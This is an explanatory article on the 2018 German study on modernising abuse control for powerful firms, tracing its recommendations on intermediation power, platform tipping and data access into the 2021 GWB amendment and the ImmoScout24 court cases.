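# The 2018 German study on abuse of market power in digital markets by Schweitzer, Haucap, Kerber and Welker

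## What was the study asked to find out, and what general answer did it give?

*Modernisierung der Missbrauchsaufsicht für marktmächtige Unternehmen* ("Modernising the Law on Abuse of Market Power") is a study of German competition law that two lawyers and two economists wrote in 2018 for Germany's Federal Ministry for Economic Affairs and Energy. It examines abuse control, the rules that forbid powerful firms to exploit their position or unfairly obstruct others. In Germany these rules are in the competition act, the Gesetz gegen Wettbewerbsbeschränkungen (GWB), and Article 102 of the EU treaty applies alongside them. The ministry wanted to know whether the rules allow the authorities to step in early enough, above all against large digital platforms. The study's 13 recommendations were to keep the general threshold for intervention where it was and have parliament close a few specific gaps.

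Heike Schweitzer was a professor of law at the Humboldt University of Berlin. She has since died, and the think tank Stiftung Marktwirtschaft (2025) held a conference in her memory. Justus Haucap, an economist, directs the Düsseldorf Institute for Competition Economics (DICE). According to his *Curriculum Vitae* (2025), he was a member of the Monopolies Commission, which advises the government on competition policy, from 2006 to 2014. Wolfgang Kerber is an economist at the University of Marburg. Robert Welker, a lawyer, belonged to the same faculty as Schweitzer.

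The ministry commissioned the study in January 2018. While writing it, the authors consulted the Bundeskartellamt, Germany's competition authority, and discussed their ideas at a workshop in the ministry. They delivered the final report on 29 August 2018, and the ministry published it on 4 September. The Frankfurter Newsletter zum Recht der Europäischen Union attributed it to DICE Consult, a consultancy linked to Haucap's institute, but all four authors signed the whole text.

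### Three kinds of power in German law

Most competition laws regulate what a firm does on its own only if the firm is dominant, meaning that it has so much market power that competition no longer adequately restrains it. Section 18 of Germany's competition act (GWB) presumes that a firm is dominant if its market share is at least 40%, though the firm can rebut this. Section 19 forbids dominant firms to abuse their position.

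German law also covers firms that are not dominant, which matters for nearly everything the study recommends. Section 20(1) forbids the abuse of relative market power, meaning power over a particular firm that has no sufficient and reasonable alternative. The authority therefore compares two firms and need not show any power over the market as a whole. Haucap, Kerber and colleagues (2019) list four situations in which German law has recognised such dependence in *Modernizing the Law on Abuse of Market Power in the Digital Age*, their English summary of the study. A shop may have to stock certain brands to stay competitive, although none of the manufacturers is dominant. A manufacturer may need shelf space from a retailer that is not dominant. A firm may have invested so heavily in one business relationship that its partner can exploit its dependence. A firm may also need a scarce resource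 that someone else controls.

Unlike Section 20(1), which deals with suppliers and customers, Section 20(3) deals with competitors. It forbids firms with superior market power (a clear lead over competitors that falls short of dominance) from unfairly impeding small and medium-sized rivals. The standard example is selling below cost to drive them out.

### Why platforms strain these rules

Digital platforms tend to benefit from network effects, which make a service more valuable to its users as more people use it. The effect is direct when users benefit from more users of the same kind, as with a messaging service, and indirect when it works between different groups, as when buyers and sellers attract each other to a marketplace. A new marketplace therefore struggles to attract either group, because neither will come without the other. Many platforms pursue growth early and aggressively for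 this reason.

A large platform gains further advantages from its size. Haucap and colleagues describe how its many users generate a large pool of data, which the platform can use to improve its service or tailor it to each user. They also attract advertisers, whose money can pay for further improvements for users. The market may then "tip", moving from several platforms to a monopoly or near-monopoly.

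A platform market need not end in monopoly. Schweitzer, Haucap, Kerber and Welker call the phrase "winner takes all" too sweeping, largely because of multi-homing, the use of several competing platforms at the same time. If drivers and passengers keep two ride-hailing apps on their phones, the smaller app can still offer a passenger most of the drivers in town. Competition then survives without users losing the benefits of a large network. A platform seeking a monopoly therefore has a strong motive to make multi-homing difficult, which gives competition authorities good reason to care when it does.

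Parliament had already written some of this economics into the GWB. The 9th amendment of 2017, which followed recommendations by the Monopolies Commission, added Section 18(3a). For multi-sided markets and networks, the section requires authorities and courts to consider direct and indirect network effects; the parallel use of several services and switching costs; economies of scale connected with network effects; access to data relevant for competition; and competitive pressure from innovation.

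These criteria help to establish how powerful a platform is. As Haucap and colleagues point out, they do not widen the range of firms that abuse control covers, make abuse easier to prove, or offer guidance on what counts as abuse. Above all, they do not address the conduct by which a platform becomes dominant. If a market tips, an authority that must wait for dominance may have little competition left to protect.

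### The threshold question and four test cases

So the authors asked whether the threshold for intervention was too high, either across the board or for particular kinds of conduct. They tested it on four problems that might call for action against firms short of dominance:

- A platform that is not yet dominant may behave in a way that makes tipping much more likely.
- In a tight oligopoly, a market with only a few large sellers, firms may act in parallel without coordinating, and so shut others out.
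- A firm may draw power from strong positions in several markets together (conglomerate power).
- A go-between may hold power over the firms that need it to reach customers or suppliers (intermediation power).

For tipping and intermediation power the authors proposed new wording in the GWB. Conglomerate power they thought existing law could largely handle.

Schweitzer, Haucap, Kerber and Welker saw no gap in the law on oligopolies either, and existing law does cover much of the conduct in question. Under Section 18 of the German Competition Act, several firms can be dominant together if there is no substantial competition among them. The act presumes this when up to three firms together hold half the market, or up to five hold two thirds. Where the parallel conduct consists of contracts, such as exclusivity clauses that every large seller imposes on its dealers, the separate ban on restrictive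 agreements applies, and courts can consider the combined effect of many similar contracts. Neither rule covers parallel conduct without contracts among oligopolists that still compete substantially with one another. Such cases are fairly few, and the proposed tipping rule would cover some of those involving platforms, since it was meant to apply to members of tight platform oligopolies as well as to platforms with superior market power.

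### The general reforms the authors rejected

Germany could have lowered the threshold for all firms by copying Section 2 of the US Sherman Act, which forbids attempts to monopolise as well as monopolisation itself. In principle, such a rule covers firms on their way to dominance. But an American plaintiff has to prove a dangerous probability that the attempt will succeed, so a court must still define the market and measure the defendant's power in it, which brings back much of the difficulty the reform was meant to avoid. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Germany publishes report on modernizing the law on abuse of market power* (2018), the authors objected that the American rule had met too many difficulties in practice to serve as a model. Haucap and colleagues say in their summary that the rule has not proved more effective against the problems at hand.

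The other candidate was the merger control test, which asks whether a deal would cause a "significant impediment to effective competition" (SIEC). Extending it to conduct by a single firm would let the Bundeskartellamt act against any firm whose behaviour had that effect, dominant or not. Schweitzer, Haucap, Kerber and Welker feared too many wrongful interventions and saw no reliable way to distinguish hard but legitimate competition from a forbidden impediment. Mergers also differ from everyday conduct, because companies notify a merger once and wait for clearance, whereas they change prices, contracts and product designs all the time and have to judge for themselves whether the changes are legal.

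There were two further reasons against both models. First, the gaps the study had found were few and specific, so a general clause would have created legal uncertainty across the whole economy to solve problems in a small part of it. Second, Section 20 already gave Germany a lower threshold for certain situations. The study relies heavily on this second reason, which would not apply in a country without such a provision.

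Schweitzer and her colleagues were more open to a looser approach to market definition, but did not ask the German parliament to introduce it. An authority normally defines the relevant market first and then shows that the firm dominates it. The first step can go badly wrong on platforms. The usual test is whether customers would leave if the price rose by 5 or 10 per cent, which doesn't work for a free service. If competition clearly fails to restrain the firm's conduct and rivals are demonstrably being driven out, the authority could instead infer market power from that. Schweitzer and her colleagues found nothing in the wording of Article 102 against this approach, and good reasons for it in a few cases where market definition is especially hard. But the European courts' case law requires both steps, so any change in how Article 102 is read would have to come from those courts.

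### The cost of acting and the cost of waiting

These choices rest on the argument that any rule will lead an authority to forbid some harmless conduct, tolerate some harmful conduct, or both.

Suppose that a practice is harmful with probability *p*, and that society loses *H* if a harmful practice is tolerated and *B* if a harmless one is banned. A ban then has the lower expected loss when *p* is greater than *B*/(*B* + *H*). If the two losses are equal, the authority should ban the practice only if it thinks harm is more likely than not. If *H* is nine times *B*, it should do so whenever the chance of harm is above one in ten.

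Schweitzer and colleagues argue that in markets prone to tipping, the harm from failing to act (*H*) is large because competition is so hard to restore after the market has tipped. They think the harm from banning legitimate conduct (*B*) is smaller if the ban covers only tactics that obstruct multi-homing, and smaller still if a platform can show that its conduct was justified. Under those conditions, they prefer the risk of too much enforcement to the risk of too little. Their argument is good within its limits, but it relies on a judgement about the relative size of two harms that nobody had measured. In ordinary markets, the same reasoning favours less intervention, because new entrants can often repair the damage that an authority fails to prevent, and a general ban would affect many firms whose aggressive behaviour is the kind of competition the law is meant to encourage. It is therefore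 consistent to hold that the law should act sooner against tipping but not elsewhere.

Schweitzer, Haucap, Kerber and Welker also warned parliament against premature legislation. For example, Wolters Kluwer reports that they thought the debate over requiring firms above a certain market share to share their data with everyone was important but too new for a firm view. This caution is in some tension with the argument about irreversible harm, because the market may no longer be open to competition by the time better evidence arrives. They accepted that risk except where they could identify a mechanism, such as obstructed multi-homing, by which delay would do lasting damage.

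### One general change, and the room EU law leaves for it

The study does recommend one change that applies to the whole economy. Section 20(1) protected only small and medium-sized firms against the abuse of relative market power, and the study recommends removing that limit. It argues that large companies can be dependent too, since a well-known manufacturer may have as little choice as a small one about appearing on a platform where its customers shop. Wolters Kluwer reports that the study also recommends dropping the limit for superior market power, but the recommendation concerns only Section 20(1).

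Parliament adopted the idea in the 10th amendment to the GWB, which took effect in 2021, and added a condition. Section 20(1) now protects dependent firms of any size, but only if the other side's power clearly outweighs their own countervailing power. The condition matters mostly to large firms. A big manufacturer that needs a retailer roughly as much as the retailer needs it cannot invoke the provision in ordinary bargaining. Section 20(3) still protects only small and medium-sized competitors.

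Article 3(2) of Regulation 1/2003, the EU regulation on enforcing the Union's competition rules, allowed Germany to set its own rules here. Under that article, national competition law may not prohibit agreements between firms that affect trade between member states if EU competition law allows them. For unilateral conduct, however, member states may apply stricter laws on their own territory, and the regulation's preamble expressly mentions rules that protect economically dependent firms. Where Article 102 prohibits an abuse, a German authority must still apply it and cannot apply a milder national rule instead.

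The drawback, as Wolters Kluwer remarked, is that competition problems on platforms do not stop at national borders, and the EU could hardly leave this field to Germany. It suspected that Schweitzer, Haucap, Kerber and Welker might even have intended to start a debate in Brussels about relative market power.

### From the study to the statute

On 10 September 2018, six days after the economics minister Peter Altmaier received the study, the ministry announced a second project, the Commission "Competition Law 4.0". This expert body, with Schweitzer as one of its three chairs, was to make recommendations on European competition law by autumn 2019. Its report, *A new competition framework for the digital economy*, appeared in September 2019.

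The ministry's draft of the 10th amendment followed on 24 January 2020. *Der Entwurf zur 10. GWB Novelle*, a 2020 journal article on the draft, described as impressive how many expert reports on digital markets had independently reached similar conclusions. The reports did agree, but "independently" overstates their separation, because at least one of the study's four authors wrote or co-wrote about half of the works the article cites.

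The federal government adopted its bill in September 2020. A report printed by the Bundestag lists three starting points for it: the coalition agreement, the study and the findings of the Commission. For the parliamentary hearing of 25 November 2020, the law professor Rupprecht Podszun wrote that scholars largely agreed that the existing tools could not tame the internet giants, a bleaker view than the study had taken two years earlier. The final steps were quick, as Kühling (2021) noted in *Tackling Big Tech*. The Bundestag passed the amendment on 14 January 2021, and the Bundesrat, the chamber of the federal states, approved it in a special session on 18 January. It entered into force the next day.

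## How did the study propose to judge the power of platforms?

The study proposed new wording for platforms in two of its four test cases, intermediation power and tipping. Intermediation power concerns the businesses that reach their customers through a platform, such as hotels on a booking site, while tipping concerns the platform's competitors. A booking site can have a strong hold over hotels while competing hard with other booking sites, so the study proposed a separate rule for each problem.

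### Neither a seller nor a buyer

Section 18(1) GWB defines a dominant firm as a supplier or buyer of a certain type of goods or commercial services. A booking site fits this definition badly. It is a supplier because it finds guests for hotels and charges a commission, but it is also a kind of buyer because it needs the hotels' rooms to list. Each description leads to a different market and a different market share, and neither accounts for the hotel's fear of losing access to the people who search on that site.

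Haucap and colleagues proposed judging an intermediary's power by the share of demand it brings together and by whether the firms that sell through it have another good way to reach the same customers. Competition lawyers already knew this problem from supermarkets. A food manufacturer that loses a big chain as a customer also loses the shoppers who go there, whatever the chain's share of the grocery market. When the German retailer Rewe took over the Austrian grocer Meinl, the European Commission treated a buyer that accounted for more than 22% of a supplier's sales as indispensable to that supplier. In a German case, the grocery chain Edeka accounted for between 10 and 40% of the sales of the sparkling-wine makers concerned.

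Take a hypothetical hotel that gets 30% of its bookings from each of three booking sites and the last 10% by telephone. Suppose that each site also has 30% of the market for online hotel bookings. No site reaches the 40% share at which German law presumes dominance. Yet a hotel that leaves one of them could lose 30% of its guests, well above the Commission's 22%, and it cannot threaten to move to the other two because it is already on them. (The 22% comes from the grocery trade, so it is only a rough guide to what a hotel can survive.)

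The actual loss depends on whether travellers also check other sites. If everyone who books through the first site looks nowhere else, the hotel loses the full 30%. If two thirds of them also check the other sites and find the hotel there, it loses only 10%. Multi-homing by travellers therefore weakens a site's hold over hotels, but multi-homing by hotels does not. An authority would be wrong to treat the hotel's three listings as proof of ample choice.

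German law already covered part of this problem. The three sites together have 90% of the market, so they would be presumed jointly dominant under Section 18(6), but they could rebut that presumption by pointing to their competition for travellers. The hotel would then have to rely on the relative market power rule in Section 20(1), which in 2018 protected a family hotel but not a large chain.

### Adding the intermediary to the statute

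The study proposed adding "or as an intermediary" to Section 18(1), beside supplier and buyer. It also proposed that the factors listed in Section 18(3a) include how important a platform is for access to sales and procurement markets. A court could then consider the platform's position on all its sides together, without first deciding whether it was offering brokerage or buying supplies.

The authors regarded this as a clarification for platforms that arrange transactions. The Bundeskartellamt had already found such a platform dominant under the existing wording. In December 2017 it prohibited CTS Eventim, the operator of Germany's largest ticketing system, from using exclusive contracts to tie concert organisers and box offices to that system. Eventim was far ahead of its rivals, however, which makes it an easier case than the three booking sites.

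Search engines were harder to classify as suppliers or buyers. A search engine typically has no contract with the websites it lists, and often no money passes between them. In 2015 the Bundeskartellamt declined to open proceedings against Google after a complaint by VG Media, a collecting society for press publishers. Google had decided to show text excerpts only from publishers that allowed this free of charge. Google could be called a supplier of visibility to the publishers or a buyer of their text, and the facts give little reason to prefer either label.

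Haucap and colleagues compare search engines to credence goods, whose quality customers can judge only afterwards, if at all. Someone who searches for a hotel sees a ranking but not the hotels that a fairer ranking would have put on top. A search engine can exploit users' trust in its ranking even if its market share is modest. This source of power differs from the one in the earlier hotel example, because users could switch to another search engine in seconds and still not know whether its results were better. According to *Dealing with digital dominance*, an analysis of the study by the economic consultancy Oxera, the study reached no firm conclusion on go-betweens that have a contract with only one side.

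Oxera thought intermediation power a reasonable concept but warned against reading too much into a platform's share of intermediation. A flight booking site may handle most of the tickets sold through booking sites and still face strong competition from the airlines' own websites. This is a sound warning about measurement, but it does not count against the proposal, since the authors had made alternative routes to the customer half of their test. In the hotel example, the booking sites would lose most of their power if their customers would readily book by telephone instead.

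### What became of intermediation power

The Bundestag (2021) took up the idea but put it elsewhere in the act. It left the definition in Section 18(1) unchanged and added a new Section 18(3b). Under this provision, any assessment of an intermediary's position on a multi-sided market must consider, in particular, how important its services are for access to procurement and sales markets. This is nearly the factor that Schweitzer et al. had wanted to add to Section 18(3a). The Bundestag did not add intermediaries as a third kind of dominant firm alongside suppliers and buyers, so courts must still treat a platform as one or the other. This should cause little trouble for a booking site that charges commission, since brokerage is a commercial service. The omission matters more for search engines, where Schweitzer et al. had themselves hesitated.

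Section 18(3b) sets out what a court should consider when deciding whether a platform is dominant, but it doesn't lower any threshold, and a site with 30% of the market may well not be dominant. A second change is more useful to the hotel. The Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Gesetzes gegen Wettbewerbsbeschränkungen* (2020), the government's bill, added a separate sentence on intermediaries to Section 20(1), and that sentence became law. It applies the ban on unfair obstruction to an intermediary on a multi-sided market if other firms depend on its service to reach customers or suppliers and have no sufficient and reasonable alternative.

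The sentence on intermediaries also favours the dependent firm by leaving out a condition. The general rule on relative market power requires a clear imbalance between the two sides' power, but this sentence does not repeat that requirement. Read literally, it would let a large hotel chain with some bargaining power of its own rely on the provision if it could not do without the site.

### How a leading platform can make a market tip

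Once a platform market has tipped, even a much better offer may not restore competition. Suppose a new booking site charges hotels half the usual commission. Hotels and travellers might all be better off if they moved there together, but none gains by moving alone. Hotels can get around this problem by multi-homing, which lets them try the new site without leaving the old one.

A leading platform can obstruct multi-homing by demanding exclusivity or giving a discount for it. It can also make its service incompatible with others, so that a seller who wants to use two platforms has to enter every offer twice and start again without customer ratings. Long notice periods make it harder to leave. Even pricing that customers like can have a similar effect. If a shopper has paid a yearly fee for free delivery, a rival that charges €5 for delivery has to sell the same article for €5 less to match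 the total price. Oxera cites Amazon's Prime membership as an example, since it lowers what members pay for individual purchases and also gives them less reason to shop elsewhere.

Existing law covered these tactics mainly where the platform was already dominant, as Eventim was, or where the competitor was small or medium-sized. The study therefore proposed a new provision, as Section 20a or Section 20(6), that would forbid a platform to obstruct multi-homing or switching if the obstruction was capable of promoting tipping. The ban would apply to platforms with superior market power and to members of a tight oligopoly of platforms. It would include oligopolists because a market can tip even when no platform has a clear lead. If three platforms of similar size compete, for example, any of them might win the whole market by locking in its users first.

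Smaller platforms would remain free to use the same tactics, for good economic reasons. A hotel that signs an exclusive contract with a site that brings 5% of its bookings gives up access to almost all other travellers, so the small site has to offer a lot in return. If the offer succeeds, the site gains the loyal users it needs to challenge the leader. A hotel gives up much less by signing exclusively with the leading site, but doing so deprives smaller sites of listings they need to attract travellers. As Oxera notes, the study accepted that growing entrants may legitimately make multi-homing less attractive, and so may firms such as Apple that invest heavily in a closed system.

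The authority would have to show that a platform covered by the ban had obstructed multi-homing or switching in a way that could promote tipping, but not that the obstruction had already harmed consumers. The platform could then justify its conduct by showing an objective reason or a gain in efficiency. For instance, a ride-hailing service might argue that drivers who accept trips on two apps at once keep cancelling on passengers. Haucap and colleagues accept that if multi-homing really does make a service less efficient, the market may still tip into monopoly despite their rule.

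### Can anyone see tipping coming?

Schweitzer, Haucap, Kerber and Welker doubted that authorities could recognise an approaching tipping point in time. Their proposed rule against conduct that promotes tipping required authorities only to judge which way a particular practice pushes a market, which is easier than predicting when the market will tip. An authority may be able to say that an exclusivity clause keeps listings away from the leader's rivals even if it has no idea whether or when the market will tip.

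Oxera had some reservations about the rule. It asked when a market is in enough danger of tipping to justify action against a firm that is not dominant. The answer depends on how strong the network effects are, whether they run in both directions, at what size they set in, and how often people use the service. If an authority applies the rule to a market that was never likely to tip, it may prevent platforms from competing vigorously without any benefit. Oxera also pointed out that some markets will tip whatever the firms do. The rule could not preserve competition in those markets, though it might help a later challenger enter.

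The study also considered how to distinguish an attempt to make a market tip from aggressive competition on price or quality. It suggested asking whether the practice is profitable only if the firm eventually obtains a monopoly, which is close to the usual test for predatory pricing. It conceded that this test would miss some harmful practices and that no clear line exists. For example, a yearly delivery fee may be profitable from the first month and still lock customers in. To address the remaining risk of error, the study relied on the defence of justification and argued that a mistaken ban is easier to reverse than tipping. However, a mistaken ban will be reversed only if somebody notices the mistake, and a discount that no platform dares to offer leaves little evidence of the good it would have done.

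### The tipping rule that parliament enacted

Section 20(3a) differs from the proposal in several ways. It applies to a firm with superior market power on a multi-sided market or network. Such a firm breaks the law if it hinders competitors from achieving their own network effects and so creates a serious risk of considerably restricting competition on the merits, meaning competition through better or cheaper services.

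The rule no longer covers oligopolies. This leaves a gap if two platforms are equally strong and one locks in its users at the other's expense, because neither has superior power over the other. The gap matters less if both obstruct a much smaller third platform, since each may well have superior power over that one. The study's proposed rule would have covered the two equal platforms as well.

In other respects parliament went further than the study had proposed. The study had named two kinds of conduct, obstructing multi-homing and obstructing switching. *First practical experiences with the private enforcement of the German ‘tipping paragraph’*, by the law firm Hausfeld, explains that the statute covers any hindrance to competitors' network effects, although the legislative materials mention those two as the main targets. It adds that the provision gives rivals no right to share the leader's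 network or connect to it. The statute does not mention tipping, and parliament did not follow advice to limit the ban to markets in concrete danger of it. Parliament also left out the express defence of justification, which the study had considered important for avoiding excessive enforcement.

### The Berlin property portals

The courts soon had to interpret the new wording when Immowelt, a property portal that belonged to the publisher Axel Springer, sought an injunction against ImmoScout24, the market leader. Clifford Chance's *first application of new german prohibition on platform market tipping* (2021) describes the prohibition as probably the first of its kind in Europe. Immowelt was not a small business, but Section 20(3a) refers to competitors without specifying their size.

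ImmoScout24 offered estate agents a "List First" discount of 10% on their monthly fee if they advertised 95% of their properties only on ImmoScout24 for the first seven days. Taylor Wessing's *legal protection against tipping* (2021) reports that 56% of all contacts between advertisers and house-hunters took place within that week, and that 30% of the advertisements were offline by the end of it. If an agent had 100 properties and the 30% applied evenly, the rival portal Immowelt would get five of the advertisements fresh and 66 a week late, and would never get the other 29.

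On 8 April 2021 the Regional Court of Berlin banned the discount by interim injunction. It found that a week's head start amounted to exclusivity in practice. Listings at ImmoScout24 had risen suddenly after the discount began, while those at Immowelt had fallen. The judges also held that the case was urgent because online platforms always carry a risk of tipping.

ImmoScout24 changed the terms to cover 75% of an agent's properties for 14 days. In the example above, Immowelt would now get 25 fresh advertisements, but the rest would arrive even later. Another chamber of the court prohibited this version on 14 December 2021, calling the discount a prime example of what parliament had wanted to stop. It considered a practice unlawful if it could in principle shut out competitors. ImmoScout24 then let agents switch off the exclusivity, but the court found that this changed little in practice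 and ruled against the company for a third time on 24 February 2022.

By then the Higher Regional Court of Berlin had announced, in an indicative ruling of nearly 65 pages on 11 February 2022, that it intended to dismiss ImmoScout24's appeal in the first case as manifestly unfounded. ImmoScout24 withdrew the appeal. Frontier Economics, which had advised ImmoScout24, notes in *First final judgement based on new tipping paragraph in German competition law* that this made the injunction the first final decision under Section 20(3a). It also stresses that finding the right moment to intervene takes detailed economic analysis.

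The higher court held that the ban can apply before a market has begun to tip, and that the platform need not have the power to make it tip on its own. It was stricter about risk than the second chamber. A court has to look for concrete signs in the particular market, as a theoretical possibility of harm is not enough. There must be a danger of a self-reinforcing process that ends in a lasting position close to monopoly, and a prediction that the leader will become dominant in the ordinary sense is not sufficient. The judges thus brought tipping back into a provision that does not mention it, and partly answered Oxera's worry about markets that are unlikely to tip.

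Schweitzer, Haucap, Kerber and Welker also proposed a test for legitimate competition. A platform may improve its own offer even if its rivals lose users as a result, and a court can ask whether the measure would make business sense even if it did not obstruct rivals. This resembles their question about practices that are profitable only if the platform can expect a monopoly, but it is easier to apply because a court need not predict that the monopoly will come about.

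The test is less clear-cut for ImmoScout24 than the outcome suggests. The court found that the discount was aimed at keeping agents off competing portals and helped ImmoScout24 only indirectly. But getting new flats a week before anyone else makes a portal more attractive to house-hunters, which is a direct commercial benefit. The exclusive week therefore both helps ImmoScout24 and weakens its competitors. The discount still counts against ImmoScout24 because house-hunters as a whole gained nothing from it. Without it, agents could have shown the same flats on both portals from the first day.

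These decisions are good evidence that Section 20(3a) can work quickly. The first injunction came less than three months after the provision took effect, and the court did not have to establish dominance. They are much weaker evidence of the provision's outer limits. All of them concerned one discount scheme in one market, and the study's narrower proposal would very probably have covered it too, since the market leader was rewarding agents for not multi-homing. ImmoScout24 was so far ahead that, as Hausfeld notes, the court could in theory have applied the ordinary ban on abuse of dominance instead. The Federal Court of Justice could not rule on how far the broader wording reaches, because these were interim proceedings, which in Germany end at the higher regional court.

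## When should a company have to give others access to its data?

A leading platform can also hold rivals back by keeping data to itself, and so can companies that aren't platforms. For example, a workshop that wants to service connected tractors may need readings that only the manufacturer receives. The study examined when competition law should require the manufacturer to share them. According to the study, the case for access is strongest where machines generate the data automatically at little extra cost. It also proposed adding a provision to the statute to cover claims against companies that are not dominant.

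### What sharing costs

Many firms can use the same data at once. When a garage reads a fault code from a car, the manufacturer can still use that code. Haucap and colleagues therefore expect wider access to bring more innovation, competition and efficiency, as long as companies still have a reason to gather the data.

Whether companies will still collect data if they have to share it depends largely on cost. Suppose a mapping company would spend €10 million on surveying roads and could earn €12 million if it kept the map to itself. If sharing the map with rivals cut its earnings to €8 million, it would do the survey only if the rivals paid at least €2 million. In general, a firm that spends *C* on data, earns *R* after sharing and receives *F* in fees will collect the data only if *R* + *F* is at least *C*. A tractor logs its engine temperature anyway, to protect the engine, so *C* is close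 to zero and the manufacturer will keep logging even if it has to share.

This is why the study proposed a lower threshold for requiring access to data that a company produces as a by-product, without special investment. The reasoning is sound, but whether data is a by-product is a matter of degree. Transmitting, storing and cleaning the readings costs money, and a manufacturer may fit more sensors than the engine needs in the hope of selling the data. A court would have to ask which of these costs the company would have incurred anyway.

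Privacy law sets a separate limit. A car's location history reveals where its driver lives and works, so under EU data protection law a carmaker needs a legal basis, such as the driver's consent, to pass it on. Removing names and number plates helps if a garage only wants statistics on brake wear, but not if it wants to warn a particular driver.

### What a dominant firm already has to share

Firms may normally choose whom they deal with. The essential facilities doctrine is an exception for dominant firms that control something others cannot do without, such as the only port on a ferry route. The European Court of Justice set strict conditions in its 1998 *Bronner* judgment, which concerned an Austrian newspaper publisher that wanted to use a larger competitor's home-delivery network. The competitor's refusal would be abusive only if it was likely to eliminate all competition from the publisher,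 it had no objective justification, and the network was indispensable, with no actual or potential substitute. The publisher lost because it could sell its paper by post and in kiosks. Where intellectual property is involved, the Court has also asked whether a refusal blocks a new product that customers want.

Schweitzer, Haucap, Kerber and Welker thought that courts could already apply the essential facilities doctrine to data. In Germany, courts could use Section 19(2) no. 1 GWB, the general ban on unfair obstruction by dominant firms. The claimant would have to show that the dominant firm had exclusive control of data essential for entering an adjacent market, and the court would then weigh the legitimate interests on both sides. They recommend that courts be more flexible here than with physical infrastructure or intellectual property, because data can cost so little to produce. Sharing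 data also doesn't use it up, while infrastructure such as a port has limited capacity.

The Court of Justice has since relaxed the conditions in a different way. In February 2025 it ruled on Google's refusal to admit a charging app to Android Auto, its system for using phone apps on a car's screen. The Court held that when a dominant firm has built a platform for other companies to use as well, shutting one of them out can be an abuse even if that company could survive without access. The ruling does little to help someone seeking machine data, since many manufacturers collect such data only for their own use.

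### Training data and locked-in buyers

The doctrine also fits poorly when a company wants a large dataset to train a learning algorithm. Such a company often wants to compete directly with the data holder rather than enter an adjacent market, and it may be unable to say in advance which records it needs. The study recommended looking for solutions outside general competition law.

In *Reinventing Capitalism in the Age of Big Data* (2018), Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Thomas Ramge proposed a "data-for-all" law. It would require firms above a certain market share to give competitors access to a portion of their data, and that portion would rise with market share. The law is meant to offset the advantage a firm gains when its many users keep improving its algorithm. Haucap and colleagues regard the design and limits of such a duty as completely open.

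The idea is hard to apply to a search engine. Someone has to define the market before measuring any firm's share of it. Rare queries are probably the most valuable to a small rival, which sees too few of them, but they are also the most likely to identify the person who typed them. If the regulator removes them, the rival receives mostly data it already has. The EU has since adopted a narrower version in its Digital Markets Act of 2022, which requires Google to offer competing search engines data on rankings, queries, clicks and views on fair terms, with personal data anonymised. This duty applies only to search engines run by firms that the Commission has designated, so the EU did not have to set a threshold for the whole economy.

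The study treated the buyer of a machine differently, because the buyer has a contract. For example, a combine manufacturer may store ten years of a farmer's harvest records that a competing machine cannot use. For such disputes, the study first considered contract law, including the rules on unfair standard terms, and competition law if the manufacturer was dominant or had relative market power over the farmer. Contract law is easier to use than competition law because the farmer does not have to prove market power. But it works less well if the contract does not mention the data and the manufacturer controls the server. It also does not help an independent mechanic, who has no contract with the manufacturer.

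### An independent garage and a carmaker

The study found a gap in cases like the mechanic's. Podszun (2021), writing on craft businesses in the digital economy, also lists access to data for car repairs among his first examples, along with predictive maintenance of connected devices and work in smart homes.

A hypothetical carmaker has 15% of new-car sales. Its cars measure the wear on their brake pads and send the readings to the company's server. When the pads are nearly worn out, the carmaker's app alerts the driver and offers an appointment at an authorised dealer for €450. An independent garage nearby would do the job for €300, but the driver books with the dealer before the garage knows the car needs new pads.

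With 15% of sales, the carmaker is unlikely to be dominant in the market for new cars. A court might define a separate market for servicing that brand, but the garage could not rely on that. It would be easier for the garage to show that the carmaker has relative market power under Section 20(1). A garage that specialises in the brand and has bought the brand's tools and training has few alternatives, so its claim is much stronger than that of a garage that gets a tenth of its work from the brand.

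Before 2021, even the specialist garage could be refused brake readings on another ground, that the carmaker had never given them to any outside company. According to Haucap and colleagues, when courts weighed the parties' interests, they required that the resource be normally accessible in the course of market dealings. The rule made some sense for branded goods, which manufacturers are in business to sell. For data, it had the odd effect of making a carmaker that shared with nobody safer from access claims than one that shared with a few partners.

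The study proposed clarifying in Section 20(1) that a firm can be dependent on another because it needs data to create substantial value within a "value creation network", a group of firms whose products and services work together around something like a connected car. This would apply only to data that was generated automatically by a machine or by the use of a service, and that the other firm exclusively controlled. Refusing access could then be unfair even if no market for the data existed yet.

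Under that wording the specialist garage would get past the first two questions, dependence and the missing market, but could still lose. The court would weigh the garage's interest in competing for repairs, and the driver's interest in saving €150, against the carmaker's reasons for refusing. Some of those reasons would justify only conditions on access, such as a charge for running the server or a requirement that the driver agree. The carmaker's objection would be stronger if the garage demanded direct access to the car's electronics, where a mistake could disable the brakes, or wanted the software that predicts when pads will fail. That software may have taken years to develop, so the by-product argument does not apply to it.

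There is also an economic objection to helping the garage at all. Carmakers compete for buyers, so a brand with expensive servicing should have to sell its cars for less. If it does, access to the data may merely shift part of the cost from repairs to the purchase price. But buyers would have to estimate repair bills years ahead, which few can do, and a lower purchase price doesn't help people who already own the car. The study considered intervention most promising where buyers were locked in.

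Carmakers already faced some limits before the reform. EU rules on vehicle approval require them to give independent repairers diagnostic and repair information, and in 2023 the Court of Justice held that Fiat Chrysler could not impose its own conditions on that access, such as prior registration. This access helps a garage once the car is in the workshop, but it is less useful when the garage needs to know about the worn pads while the car is still on the road.

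### What parliament wrote into the act

Parliament changed the rules for dominant firms although the study had advised against it. The old Section 19(2) no. 4 dealt with access to networks and other infrastructure, and according to the law firm Heuking (2021), lawyers had read it narrowly, with physical infrastructure in mind. The new version covers goods and commercial services generally and expressly includes data. A dominant firm abuses its position if it refuses to give access in return for adequate payment and three conditions are met: access is objectively necessary to operate on an upstream or downstream market, the refusal threatens to eliminate effective competition there, and the refusal is not objectively justified.

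*Amending German competition law for digital regulation*, an article on the reform, points out that the new law departs from the study. Schweitzer, Haucap, Kerber and Welker saw no need for a statutory example on data because refusing access could already be abusive. The practical difference may be small, but the new text could even work against what they wanted. It sets the same conditions for a costly road survey as for an engine log. A claimant who cannot show that effective competition is at risk may still turn to the more flexible Section 19(2) no. 1, but the data holder will reply that parliament has settled the conditions for data in no. 4. Courts can avoid this result by considering the cost of the data when they assess justification and set the fee.

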